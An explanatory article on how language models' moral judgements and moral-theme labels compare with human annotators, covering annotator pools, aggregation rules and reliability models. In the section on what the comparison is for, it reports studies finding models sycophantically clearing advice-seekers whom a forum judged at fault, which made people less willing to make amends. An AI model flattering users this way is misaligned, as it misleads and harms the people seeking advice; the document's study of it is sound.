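# How language models' moral judgements compare with those of human annotators

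## What is being compared, and why

A language model is a computer program that learns to write text from very large amounts of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask these models moral questions, and researchers compare the answers with those humans gave to the same questions. Both do moral classification, which means reading a text or a description of an act and giving it a moral label. The people who supply the human labels are called annotators. Some are crowd workers paid a small sum per item, some are trained coders or members of a survey panel, and a great many are internet forum users who were not writing with research in mind.

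*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writer whose brother gets into graduate school and asks for help with the cost. The writer can afford it but has two children, and asks whether it is okay not to pay. One verdict is that the writer is right, because parents owe more to their children, and another is that the writer is wrong, because family comes first and the chance comes once in a lifetime. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60 readers in 100 say "wrong" and 40 say "right", and that a model says "wrong" every time it is asked. The model agrees with most of the readers, but its answers don't reflect the view of the other 40. Russo and colleagues found this behaviour in real models when they repeatedly put 1,618 dilemmas to ten of them. Even the best models often settled on a single dominant verdict in the cases that divided people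 most evenly.

How well a model matches human judgement also depends on which people it is compared with. The dilemma came from r/AmItheAsshole, a section of the discussion site Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and commenters say who was in the wrong. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, point out that nobody knows the cultural background of Reddit's users and that Americans typically dominate its forums. They took their human answers from a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners who bring in a dilemma. They concede that the guests are an imperfect standard too, since people on air may avoid controversial opinions. Still, a model could agree with the Reddit commenters and disagree with the Danish guests, and both results would be correct.

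### Verdicts and themes

Moral classification covers two tasks that are easily confused. In a verdict task, annotators judge an act, for example by deciding whether it was wrong not to pay. In a theme task, they name the moral concern that a text expresses, whether or not they share it. A reader can label the sentence "You don't walk out on your own brother" as expressing loyalty even if they think the writer owes the brother nothing. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, cites a large collection of theme annotations, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which people annotated some 35,000 tweets for moral sentiment.

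Disagreement about the verdict means something different from disagreement about the theme. Two people who differ on the verdict may both have understood the story but weigh children against siblings differently, and clearer instructions would not make them agree. In *Scruples*, a collection of some 32,000 anecdotes from the same Reddit forum, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) treat such division as a fact about the community and ask models to predict the whole split of votes. When two people differ on the theme, it is more likely that one missed the irony or that the guidelines did not specify whether "family comes first" belongs under loyalty or care. Training the coders can remove some of this disagreement, though probably not all, because a person who cares little for authority may fail to notice an appeal to it. So a model's departure from human theme labels is most likely a misreading,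 whereas its departure from human verdicts may be either a misreading or a different moral judgement.

Asking people for the reasons behind their verdicts falls somewhere in between. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had annotators label short moral cases and, where they called an act wrong, pick the principles at stake from a list of ten. Agreement among the annotators on the final labels was 0.881 across all cases. On the principles, the overlap between annotators (the principles both chose, divided by those either chose) was only 0.42. Overlap on a list of ten is bound to be lower than agreement on a two-way label, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, people can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

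Theme tasks need a list of themes, and the usual one comes from moral foundations theory, the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. They hold that moral concerns fall into a handful of kinds, the "foundations", which people weigh differently:

- care, the concern with suffering and harm
- fairness, the concern with cheating
- loyalty, the concern with betrayal of one's group
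- authority, the concern with respect and its subversion
- sanctity, the concern with purity and degradation
- liberty, the concern with domination, a later addition

Not every study uses the full list of foundations. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) has five scenarios for each of the first five foundations and none for liberty, while the benchmark MoralBench covers all six. A text about standing up to a bullying boss could therefore get different labels in different studies, even if everyone read it correctly. The theory also matters for choosing annotators, because in the United States the weight people give each foundation correlates with their politics. A pool that leans one way politically may therefore favour some foundations over others.

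Researchers use the foundations to profile respondents as well as to label texts. They give a model the questionnaire that psychologists give to people and measure how much it endorses each foundation. Such a profile may not predict the model's verdicts well. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, reports a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old models. The models' abstract endorsements explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

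### Pool, population and reference label

The annotator pool is the set of people whose labels a study uses, and the target population is the set of people the conclusion is about. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 727 people through an online platform to rate 144 moral scenarios. The target population was the United States, and the pool matched it in ethnicity, gender and age. Matching on those traits does not establish that the pool also resembled the country in religion or party, which could matter more than age for moral questions. Readers therefore need to know which characteristics were matched to interpret a claim that a pool is "representative".

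A reference label is the single human answer, usually the majority's, against which researchers score the model. In one *Scruples* anecdote, the narrator shut the door on a salesman before he could speak. All seven commenters who voted put the salesman in the wrong, so the label became "other" (meaning the other party). A vote of four to three would have produced the same label. Machidon and colleagues call their majority label a "pragmatic comparison point" and say it is not moral ground truth, which is easy to forget when reading a table of accuracy figures.

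### From answer keys to "whose opinions?"

Large collections of everyday moral judgements appeared around 2020. For Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues gathered 292,000 rules of thumb, which are one-sentence judgements such as "it is rude to arrive late", based on situations from two Reddit forums, a set of short everyday stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Annotators also estimated what share of people would agree with a rule, in bands from under 1% to over 90%, so the dataset partly records people's guesses about other people's views.

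ETHICS, by Hendrycks and colleagues, came out in the same year and has five parts, named after strands of moral thought. In the commonsense part, the annotator or model decides whether an act is wrong. The deontology part (the ethics of duty) asks for a judgement on whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable, and the justice part on whether someone's expectation or treatment is reasonable. In the utilitarian part, the annotator or model chooses which of two options is better for overall welfare, and in the virtue part, decides whether a person's conduct shows a given trait. Machidon and colleagues found that many of the items can be answered from factual plausibility or telltale words alone, which weakens the dataset as a test of moral judgement. For their own study, they hand-picked 500 items that seemed to need moral consideration.

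Developers trained systems, including Delphi, on collections like these and treated the labels as correct answers. They counted how often the output matched the label, but that accuracy score does not show which community supplied the labels. Lourie and colleagues had said that they wanted to predict a community's norms, and that deciding which norms to build into a machine was a separate problem.

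*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) made the question in its title the main one. The researchers built a dataset, OpinionQA, from opinion polls of the American public, and compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread among different demographic groups. Poll questions have no right answer, so they measured resemblance rather than accuracy. They found that the models' opinions could differ from those of demographic groups. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) applied the same question to Social Chemistry 101, whose labels had been used as correct answers in 2020. The public release contains no demographic information about the annotators, so they got it from the dataset's creators. They then took the 400 rules that had each been labelled by 50 people and looked at which groups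 the models' answers resembled.

### What the comparison is for

Many people already treat models as moral advisers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. To judge that advice, they took 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had voted to be in the wrong, and found that 11 models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. Such answers may affect how people behave. In an experiment with 804 people, those who read a flattering answer about a hypothetical conflict rated themselves as more in the right and were less willing to make amends. Because the forum had found fault with every writer, the models could disagree with it only by being lenient. The 51% figure alone cannot separate flattery from honest disagreement, which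 may sometimes be justified. Cheng and colleagues add that the human answers probably reflect American norms and that they are not trying to define ideal behaviour.

A model that stands in for human annotators should be judged only on how well it predicts what people would have said. Dillion and colleagues suggest that researchers ask the model to estimate the average human rating, the spread of ratings and the share of people who would choose each option, instead of treating it as a respondent. A model with very poor moral judgement could in principle do this well. Models already do related work in moral psychology. For example, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used one to classify Reddit comments as certain or uncertain, which human coders would otherwise have done.

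The comparison also serves as an audit of a model's values, and the disagreements are the audit's findings. MINT Research reports a 2025 study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 Reddit dilemmas. Llama 2 found the poster at fault in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 86.9%. Among the human votes in one part of *Scruples*, which come from earlier posts on the same forum, 29.8% blamed the poster alone and 54.4% blamed the other party alone. The posts differ, so the comparison is rough, but Llama 2 looks far harsher than the forum and Claude Haiku much more lenient.

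### The steps in any such study

Whatever their purpose, researchers follow the same steps. They find people, choose items, reduce the human answers to a form they can compare with the model's, give the model the same items, and compute a score.

| Step | Russo and colleagues | Machidon and colleagues | Dillion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Reddit commenters | Three annotators per item, from a pool of five | 727 people from an online platform, matched to the US in ethnicity, gender and age |
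| Items | 1,618 rewritten Reddit dilemmas | 500 short cases from ETHICS | 144 moral scenarios |
| Aggregation | Share of "acceptable" verdicts | Majority label | Average rating and full spread of ratings |
| Prompt | A verdict, as many times as there are human verdicts | One label in a fixed format | A rating, or an estimate of how people would answer |
| Score | Gap between the human and model shares | Share of items on which the model matches the majority | Distance between the two spreads, and closeness to the average |

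A choice at any of these steps can change the result. Forum users can read each other's comments before they vote. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 15.9% of judgements changed or lost confidence after people saw how the forum had split, against 5.3% in a control group, so Reddit verdicts are probably not independent. Researchers also aggregate votes from the same forum differently. Chen and colleagues count "everyone is at fault" as a verdict against the poster, while Russo and colleagues discard those votes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rearranged the prompt's instructions, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict, and found that the structured versions agreed only 67.6% of the time. They had balanced their sample across types of verdict, so the figure may not apply to the forum's usual mix of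 posts.

The choice of score can affect the result as much as any earlier choice. If 60 readers judge the refusal in the brother's graduate school case wrong and 40 find it acceptable, a model that always answers "wrong" matches the majority label. Machidon and colleagues' method would count this as a full match, but by Russo and colleagues' measure the model's answers differ from the readers' by 0.40, because 40% of the readers found the refusal acceptable and the model never did.

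## Who the human annotators are

Researchers seldom draw annotators at random from the population they want to describe. Some people are more likely than others to be recruited through crowd-work sites, forums, coding teams, online panels and even surveys that select respondents at random, and those recruited may judge differently from those who aren't.

### How a pool comes to differ from the population

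Part of the population may have no chance of being selected as annotators, which survey researchers call a coverage error. Suppose people are asked online whether it is wrong to move a frail parent into a care home. The pool will include adult children who face that decision but miss many of the parents, because they rarely go online, so the results will underrepresent the views of the people being moved.

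Self-selection occurs when people decide whether to take part for reasons related to their views. For example, a post about cutting off an overbearing mother will attract people who have done the same, while readers with untroubled families scroll past. The replies may therefore favour cutting her off more than the readership as a whole would. The Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare, also relied on volunteers.

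Non-response can distort a study even when the researchers choose whom to ask. If an interviewer asks whether it is wrong for unmarried couples to live together, the most devout households may be the least willing to discuss it with a stranger. The error equals the share of people who refuse, multiplied by the difference between those who answer and those who refuse. Suppose half refuse, and 40% of those who answer disapprove, compared with 60% of those who refuse. The survey result will be 40%, when the true figure is 50%. Interviewing more people won't reduce this error if the same kind of people keep refusing.

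### Paid crowd workers

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where employers post small paid tasks and registered workers choose the ones they want. Forbes and colleagues used it to label Social Chemistry 101 between November 2019 and May 2020, and Galarnyk and colleagues report that all the workers lived in the United States. Most of the 292,000 rules of thumb have labels from only one worker each, so nobody can tell whether those labels reflect a widely shared norm or one person's quirk.

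The 400 rules with 50 labels each are more informative, although all the labels came from the same 100 people, who labelled about 200 rules each. Of these 100 people, 56 were women, 62 had a bachelor's degree and 64 had no children. Only 11 were 50 or older, and none was over 69. 83 described themselves only as White and 2 only as Black. In the sample that Dillion and colleagues matched to the United States on ethnicity, 57.8% were White and 13.6% Black.

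Some of these traits are directly relevant to the judgements. One of the 400 rules is that it is dramatic to run to the doctor every time a child feels sick, and nearly two thirds of the people in the pool had no children. Another rule, close to the graduate school dilemma, is that one should always help out one's family with money, and an annotator's answer may well depend on how much money they have. Galarnyk and colleagues list nine characteristics of the annotators, but not religion or political party.

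The workers were guessing at other people's agreement, but their own views may still have influenced their guesses. Galarnyk and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how widely others share their opinions, and a guess about "people" probably starts from the people one knows. At best, then, the labels represent American Mechanical Turk workers of early 2020 who were willing to take this job, and any claim about older Americans would rest on 11 workers.

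### Reddit's volunteers

The commenters on r/AmItheAsshole are volunteers. The forum has 24 million members, according to the magazine Nautilus, but few of them judge any one post. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) covers 369,161 posts from April 2018 to July 2021, with about 11.3 million comments that gave a verdict, or about 31 per post. The posts that Russo and colleagues collected from the second half of 2024 averaged about 30 direct replies each. A few very popular posts probably pull these averages up, so the forum's view of a given case is usually the view of a few dozen people at most, who came across the post and chose to answer it.

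Most of the others who express an opinion do so by upvoting someone else's comment. Yudkin and colleagues therefore weighted each comment by its upvotes to measure how harshly the forum judged a post. Ignoring the upvotes gave almost the same result, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two scores. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The verdicts still aren't independent, though, because commenters can read one another's comments before writing their own.

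Little is known about who the commenters are. Yudkin and colleagues cite a figure that 44% of Reddit users are aged 18 to 29, but it covers the whole site, not this forum specifically. Only a small share of commenters state their age or sex. Russo and colleagues estimated commenters' age, sex and political leaning from the other Reddit forums where they had posted. Earlier research had scored forums from −1 to +1 on how young or old, how feminine or masculine, and how left- or right-wing they were. Each commenter received the average score of the forums they used, weighted by how often they had commented in each. These scores may describe thousands of commenters fairly well as a group but be wrong about many individuals. For example, a young person who comments mainly in a forum for retired people would be scored as old.

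### How Reddit's verdicts compare with those of other people

Yudkin and colleagues compared Reddit's judgements with those of two other groups. One was a group of 1,227 online workers, who gave their own verdicts on 5,090 of the posts. The correlation between their judgements and Reddit's was 0.59, so one set accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

The study's design affects this correlation in both directions. On average only 3.4 workers read each post, and an average over so few people is noisy, which lowers the correlation. Yudkin and colleagues also picked equal numbers of posts that Reddit had cleared, condemned and disagreed about. The forum clears far more people than it condemns, so this selection contained unusually many clear condemnations, and a wider spread of cases tends to raise a correlation. The result shows moderate agreement between two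 online groups. The researchers' claim that it supports generalising Reddit's judgements to the broader population seems too strong, because the workers were volunteers as well. Their average age was 33.6, and 717 of the 1,227 were women.

For the second check, they recruited 510 people online in proportions that matched the US census. These people described something they had done that made them worry they were in the wrong, and a separate group of participants judged those stories. Yudkin and colleagues then sorted the stories and the Reddit posts into the same 29 types of dilemma, such as broken promises, rudeness and violations of privacy. Across the types, the correlation between Reddit users' condemnation and the participants' judgements of wrongness was 0.68. The correlation between how often each type came up on Reddit and in the matched sample was 0.73. The most common type on Reddit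 was doing something that a partner, friend or relative disapproves of, while in the matched sample it was hurting somebody by accident.

The kinds of conduct that Reddit condemns most are, on the whole, those that other Americans think most wrong. The participants had rated how far the writer was "in the wrong", which suggests that the forum's cruder question measures much the same thing. But averages over 29 types hide much disagreement about single cases. They cannot show whether a cross-section of Americans would split 60 to 40 over the brother's tuition, as the forum might. The correlation of 0.59 is more relevant to a study that scores a model dilemma by dilemma, and it is low enough that Reddit and another group could reach opposite verdicts in many cases.

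### Trained coders

Researchers who want annotators to label the moral themes in a text, instead of judging right and wrong, often hire a small team and train it to use a codebook that defines themes such as care and loyalty and gives examples of each. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used two collections labelled this way, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. They also used the Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, for which crowd workers labelled passages from the news. The averages in the table are calculated from their totals.

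| | Twitter Corpus | Reddit Corpus | Extended Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 23, trained | 6, trained | 654 crowd workers |
| Texts | 33,686 tweets | 17,885 comments | 54,867 news passages |
| Annotations | 128,454 | 61,226 | 73,001 |
| Annotations per text | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Annotations per person | 5,585 | 10,204 | 112 |
| Agreement on care | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The agreement score in the last row is usually twice the rate of agreement minus one, so it is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree on half of their yes-or-no decisions. By that formula, the Twitter coders agreed about 85% of the time on whether a tweet expressed care, and the crowd workers agreed about two thirds of the time. Training presumably explains part of the difference, but the table can't show how much, because the texts also differed and the crowd workers only marked the foundations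 they noticed, without ruling out the others.

High agreement can also occur because a category rarely applies. The Reddit coders' agreement on sanctity was 0.83, but if few comments express sanctity, two coders will mostly agree because both leave the box empty. Their agreement on whether a comment expressed any moral concern was only 0.38.

The six coders of the Reddit Corpus can't represent the public, but its makers mainly needed careful readers who would apply one particular codebook. Each coder labelled 57% of the corpus on average, so one coder with an unusual idea of authority would affect more than half of it. If all six had similar politics, they might overlook the same appeals to tradition or loyalty and still agree closely. The crowd workers agreed less with one another, but 654 people are unlikely to share a single blind spot.

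### Panels matched to a population

A matched panel is a group of volunteers recruited to fill demographic quotas. The researcher requests a set number of, for example, women, people over 60 and Black respondents, and a recruitment platform admits volunteers until it has filled each quota. Dillion and colleagues' sample had 363 women and 360 men, with an average age of about 43. It resembles the country much more closely on the matched characteristics than the 100 workers behind Social Chemistry 101 do.

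Within each quota, though, people still choose whether to join, so a panel can match a country's demographics and still misrepresent its moral views. If half the adults in a country are religious, and 80% of religious adults and 30% of the others think a certain act is wrong, then 55% of all adults condemn it. A panel might have the right numbers of people by sex, age and ethnic group, but only 30% of the people in each quota might be religious, because religious people are less inclined to take paid surveys. Only 45% of that panel would condemn the act, even though a majority of the country does.

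The numbers are invented, but in general, matching on age, sex and ethnicity gives the right answer only if people who join panels make the same moral judgements as people of the same age, sex and ethnicity who do not. Data on those three traits cannot show whether this is true, and weighting the answers afterwards relies on a similar assumption. To test it, a researcher needs information from outside the panel on something more closely related to morality, such as religion or political party.

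Later authors sometimes describe a sample as more representative than its recruitment justifies. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compares models with what he calls a nationally representative sample of Americans. Those people had rated the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a 2015 set of one-sentence scenes in which somebody violates a particular moral foundation, for instance by copying a classmate's answers in an exam. The psychologists who wrote the scenes recruited raters from a national online panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. They accepted only people aged 18 to 40 and took equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. In their first study they recruited three groups, of 330, 192 and 94 people, and about 30 people rated each scene. In the second, 510 people chosen under the same limits rated all 132 scenes kept from the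 first.

A panel can recruit nationwide without representing the country. The age limit excludes more than half of American adults. If people over 40 judge disloyalty or disobedience more severely than younger people do, the human averages understate how severely the country as a whole judges them. The political balance is a strength in a study of moral foundations, and most matched panels ignore politics. But equal thirds would match the country only if Americans divided that way. A more accurate label would be "Americans aged 18 to 40 from an online panel, in equal political thirds". Kirgis warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single Qualtrics sample and recommends pooling several.

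### Probability samples

In a probability sample, the researchers choose the participants, and every adult in the population has a known chance of selection. The International Social Survey Programme, in which national teams ask people in many countries the same questions, uses this kind of sample. Dillion and colleagues used its 2022 survey on family and gender roles, which covers 32 countries. The programme aims for 1,400 respondents per country and requires at least 1,000. It also forbids substitution, so an interviewer turned away by one household cannot interview a willing neighbour instead. Allowing this would over-represent people who are often at home and like talking to strangers.

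A simple random sample of 1,000 people gives a percentage that is usually within about 3 points of the true one. The corresponding margin would be about 14 points for the 50 workers who labelled a rule in Social Chemistry 101, and about 18 for 30 Reddit commenters. Those two margins are too small, because they account only for chance variation in random samples, and neither group was randomly sampled. Probability sampling prevents people from selecting themselves into a survey, but the results still leave out those who decline to answer, such as the household that declined to talk about unmarried couples.

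Surveys limit the kinds of question researchers can ask. Dillion and colleagues took 38 questions about moral values from the programme and left out factual ones, such as how many people live in the respondent's home. The questions concern opinions about family life in general, not the circumstances of a particular family. Few interviewers could read out a long Reddit post and wait for a considered verdict. Researchers therefore tend to choose between realistic dilemmas judged by volunteers and short, general questions put to a sound sample. A model may do well on one kind of comparison and badly on the other.

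### Answers that a machine wrote

Every pool described so far is useful only if people write their own answers. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, crowd workers have been able to paste a question into a chatbot and copy the reply. Workers paid per item have a reason to do this, because it saves time. If they do, the human baseline consists partly of model output.

In the graduate school dilemma, suppose again that 100 participants split 60 to 40 against the refusal, and that a model always answers "wrong". Suppose also that one participant in five, in both camps, lets the model answer. Of the 80 who answer for themselves, 48 say "wrong", and the 20 machine answers bring the total to 68. The gap between model and participants falls from 40 points to 32, although neither the model nor anybody's opinion has changed. The participants also appear more united than they are. The size of the effect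 depends on how many people let a model answer, which researchers would have to measure for each platform and type of task.

The usual safeguards address problems that worried researchers recruiting on Mechanical Turk well before ChatGPT, such as careless workers, trolls, automated accounts and workers in other countries. The psychologists who created the vignettes included questions to catch careless participants. One asked which parts of the newspaper people liked to read, then a few sentences later told them to tick "classifieds" and "none of the above". In their second study, 94 of the 510 participants failed at least one of two further checks. The checks seem to have worked, since the correlation between people's political ideology and their party was 0.62 among those who passed and 0.21 among those who failed.

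A trap like this catches people who skim, but a participant who pastes the question into a chatbot would probably pass, because the chatbot processes the whole paragraph. Dillion and colleagues required participants to pass a bot check before the survey began. That helps against automated accounts, but a person can pass the check and then consult a chatbot about the 144 scenarios. This would be harder to do in front of an interviewer than when filling in a questionnaire at home.

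The vignette ratings, the Social Chemistry labels and the Reddit comments in Yudkin and colleagues' collection all predate ChatGPT, so machine-written answers are unlikely to have affected them much. Russo and colleagues gathered comments posted from July to December 2024, when any commenter could have drafted a reply with a chatbot. But the older verdicts may already be in the training data of the models tested on them, because developers train models on large amounts of Reddit text, including this forum, as Russo and colleagues note.

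## How many people's judgements become one reference

When annotators disagree about a text, researchers can use several rules to combine the answers into one reference for comparison with a language model's answer. Different rules can produce opposite labels from the same annotators' answers.

### Four rules

Suppose that three annotators decide whether a text expresses care. One says yes and two say no.

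Under majority vote, the reference label is "no". Majority vote also needs a rule for ties, and studies use different ones. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) chose a winner at random in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) counted a foundation as present if half the annotators had marked it.

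Under the inclusive rule, a single yes makes the label "yes". The reasoning is that people easily overlook moral language, so one person who spots it should count for more than two who don't. But a mistaken yes counts too, and the more annotators a text has, the more likely it is to get one. If each annotator wrongly sees care in 7% of the texts that lack it, three independent annotators will give such a text a positive label 20% of the time, and eight will do so 44% of the time. The tweets in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus have between three and eight annotations each, so the rule is looser for tweets with more annotations.

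The third rule uses a statistical model of how reliable each annotator is to estimate the probability that the text expresses care. This probability can be high even when most annotators said no.

The fourth rule keeps the full distribution, which here is one third yes and two thirds no. Lourie and colleagues did this when they asked models to predict how Reddit's votes would split. The researcher then needs a way to measure the distance between two distributions. Three annotators can also produce only four different splits, so their split is a rough guide to what a larger group would say.

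### Weighing annotators by their reliability

The standard reliability model goes back to a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who wanted to estimate clinicians' error rates without knowing the right answers. It assumes that every text has a true category, which nobody observes, and that every annotator has stable habits of error. For a yes-or-no question, two numbers describe those habits. Sensitivity is the share of texts expressing care that the annotator flags, and specificity is the share of the other texts that the annotator correctly leaves alone. Skorski and Landowska write the model like this:

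$$\Pr(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the true category of text $i$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of all texts that belong to category $k$. The last term, $\theta_{jk,\,y_{ij}}$, is the probability that annotator $j$ would give the label they gave, $y_{ij}$, if the text belonged to category $k$. The formula multiplies these probabilities for everyone who labelled the text.

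In the example, suppose that 30% of texts express care. The annotator who said yes has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. The two who said no each have the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 0.4, so they miss 60% of the texts that express care.

- If the text expresses care: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0972
- If it does not: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0316

The probability of care is 0.0972 / (0.0972 + 0.0316), or about 0.75. The yes carries a lot of weight because the first annotator rarely says yes when care is absent, while the two noes carry little because the other annotators often miss care when it is present. Even if the first annotator's sensitivity were also 0.4, the probability would still be 0.58. If the starting share of texts expressing care were only 10%, the probability would fall from 0.75 to 0.44.

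Nobody knows these sensitivities in advance, so researchers estimate them together with the labels. Annotators who tend to match the others get a high reliability, so their answers count for more, and the calculation adjusts both sets of estimates until they fit the data. Because a group that was consistently wrong would agree just as much as one that was consistently right, Skorski and Landowska start with a weak assumption that people are right more often than wrong. For a yes-or-no question, this means expecting 80% of answers to be correct, and a few dozen annotations easily outweigh that assumption.

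### The dispute over majority vote

Bulla and colleagues used majority labels to test six language models, including GPT-4, on the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. They first removed many of the difficult comments: those about French politics, where the coders agreed too little, those whose coders were unsure, and those marked both as non-moral and as expressing a foundation. They also removed comments that only one coder had labelled. This left 5,594 of nearly 17,900 comments. GPT-4 found 70% of the foundations in the majority labels (its recall), but only 48% of the foundations it flagged were in those labels (its precision).

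Bulla and colleagues then compared the models with individual people. For the comments about everyday life, they set aside each of the six coders in turn, built labels from the remaining coders' answers, and scored both that coder and the models against those labels. They used F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The coders averaged 0.59 and GPT-4 reached 0.66, although the best coder for each foundation scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 0.71 to 0.69. They suggest that GPT-4 resembles the average human judgement more closely than a single person does, which is a weaker claim than saying it reads moral language better than people do.

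Skorski and Landowska object that majority voting discards subtler moral content, which perhaps only one coder noticed, and keeps the clearer cases. They also think that setting coders aside is too fragile statistically to rank people. The first objection is fair for the main test but weaker for the comparison with people. Many of the comments probably had only three coders, so setting one aside left two. Since half the votes were enough for a positive label, either remaining coder could make the label positive, which is the same as the inclusive rule.

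*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used the inclusive rule and found the opposite problem, that language models missed more moral content than expected. Smaller models trained specifically on labelled texts did better.

The aggregation rule alone could produce both complaints. Suppose three annotators each read the same 2,000 texts, 600 of which express care. Each annotator has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.93, close to what Skorski and Landowska estimate for the average Twitter coder on care. A perfect reader, who flags exactly those 600 texts, is then scored against each set of labels.

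| | Majority vote | Inclusive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled as expressing care | 320 | 799 |
| Texts wrongly given that label | 20 | 274 |
| Texts expressing care that lack the label | 300 | 75 |
| Perfect reader's precision | 50% | 88% |
| Perfect reader's recall | 94% | 66% |

The perfect reader seems to flag far too much under majority vote and to miss a third of the cases under the inclusive rule. The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which isn't quite true of real annotators. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 reads well, because a model that really did over-flag would have low precision under majority vote too. We can't distinguish a perfect reader from a model that over-flags by using only one of the rules.

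### What the reliability model found

Skorski and Landowska applied the reliability model to the Twitter Corpus, the Reddit Corpus and the news passages of the Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which together have more than 250,000 annotations. They tested three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded. They told each one in the prompt that it was an expert in moral psychology and asked it to mark each of the five original foundations as present or absent.

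Each language model was added to the pool as one more annotator. Its error rates were estimated along with everyone else's, and it was ranked by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The models ranked at or above the 75th percentile in 38 of the 45 combinations of model, text collection and moral foundation. On sanctity in tweets, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90% and outranked every human annotator, whose average was 67%.

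A high rank means less in the Reddit Corpus, which had only six coders, so each place is worth about 14 percentile points. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick came below the average coder there on fairness. They did even worse at deciding whether a comment had any moral content, with both at the 14th percentile. A fourth model, GPT-5 mini, tested only on the news passages, was near the middle of the human range on authority, loyalty and sanctity.

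The models and the people also made different kinds of mistakes. The table shows averages across the five foundations and the three main models, calculated from Skorski and Landowska's figures.

| | Care, fairness etc. missed by models | Missed by people | Wrongly flagged by models | Wrongly flagged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter Corpus | 18% | 51% | 19% | 8% |
| Reddit Corpus | 15% | 50% | 17% | 6% |
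| News passages | 23% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

Overall, the models missed 19.4% of the foundations present, compared with 52.7% for people, and wrongly flagged 16.1% of those absent, compared with 10.1% for people. In the two collections with trained coders, the models' rate of false detections was two to three times the coders' rate. The average increase, which Skorski and Landowska call slight, is that small only because the news passages lower it.

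This matters because most texts don't express any given foundation. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 7.2% of the tweets expressing care but wrongly flagged 35.8% of the others. If 300 of 1,000 tweets expressed care, Claude would find 278 of them and wrongly flag 251 others, while the average coder would find 149 and wrongly flag 48. Claude would make 273 mistakes and the coder 199, even though Claude has the higher balanced accuracy, which gives the 300 tweets as much weight as the other 700. Claude is the better choice for a researcher who wants to find nearly every expression of care. Neither would give a good estimate of how common care is, since Claude would flag 529 tweets and the coder 197, when 300 express it.

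### Did the people miss it, or did the model imagine it?

Skorski and Landowska think that people systematically overlook moral content. They asked an independent expert to review selected posts where a language model had marked far more moral foundations than the coders, and the expert agreed with the model in most cases. In one, the writer calls a therapist's breach of confidence "immoral and extremely disrespectful", and no coder had marked any foundation. Claude marked all five, including sanctity, on the grounds that the post treats confidentiality as sacred. The coders seem to have missed something, but five foundations looks like too many. The post seems to come from Reddit, and the Reddit coders had a separate label called "thin morality", which Bulla and colleagues could not match to any foundation. Some coders may have noticed the moral language and used that label.

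*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), a study of German texts, suggests that both explanations are partly right. It defines moralization as using moral values to support a demand. Five people judged 150 passages with the same detailed instructions as five language models. The two student assistants, who had a few months' experience, flagged 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizing. The three researchers, who knew the project better, flagged 38% on average, and the language models flagged 59%. In the corpus's own labels, which experts had rechecked, the share was 49%.

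The gap between students and researchers suggests that people overlook cases until they know the definition well. But the models flagged far more than the researchers did. Becker and colleagues examined the models' flags that the human majority had rejected and found that words such as "duty" and "right" had often triggered them in neutral passages. Other rejected flags were borderline cases that a reasonable person could have judged either way.

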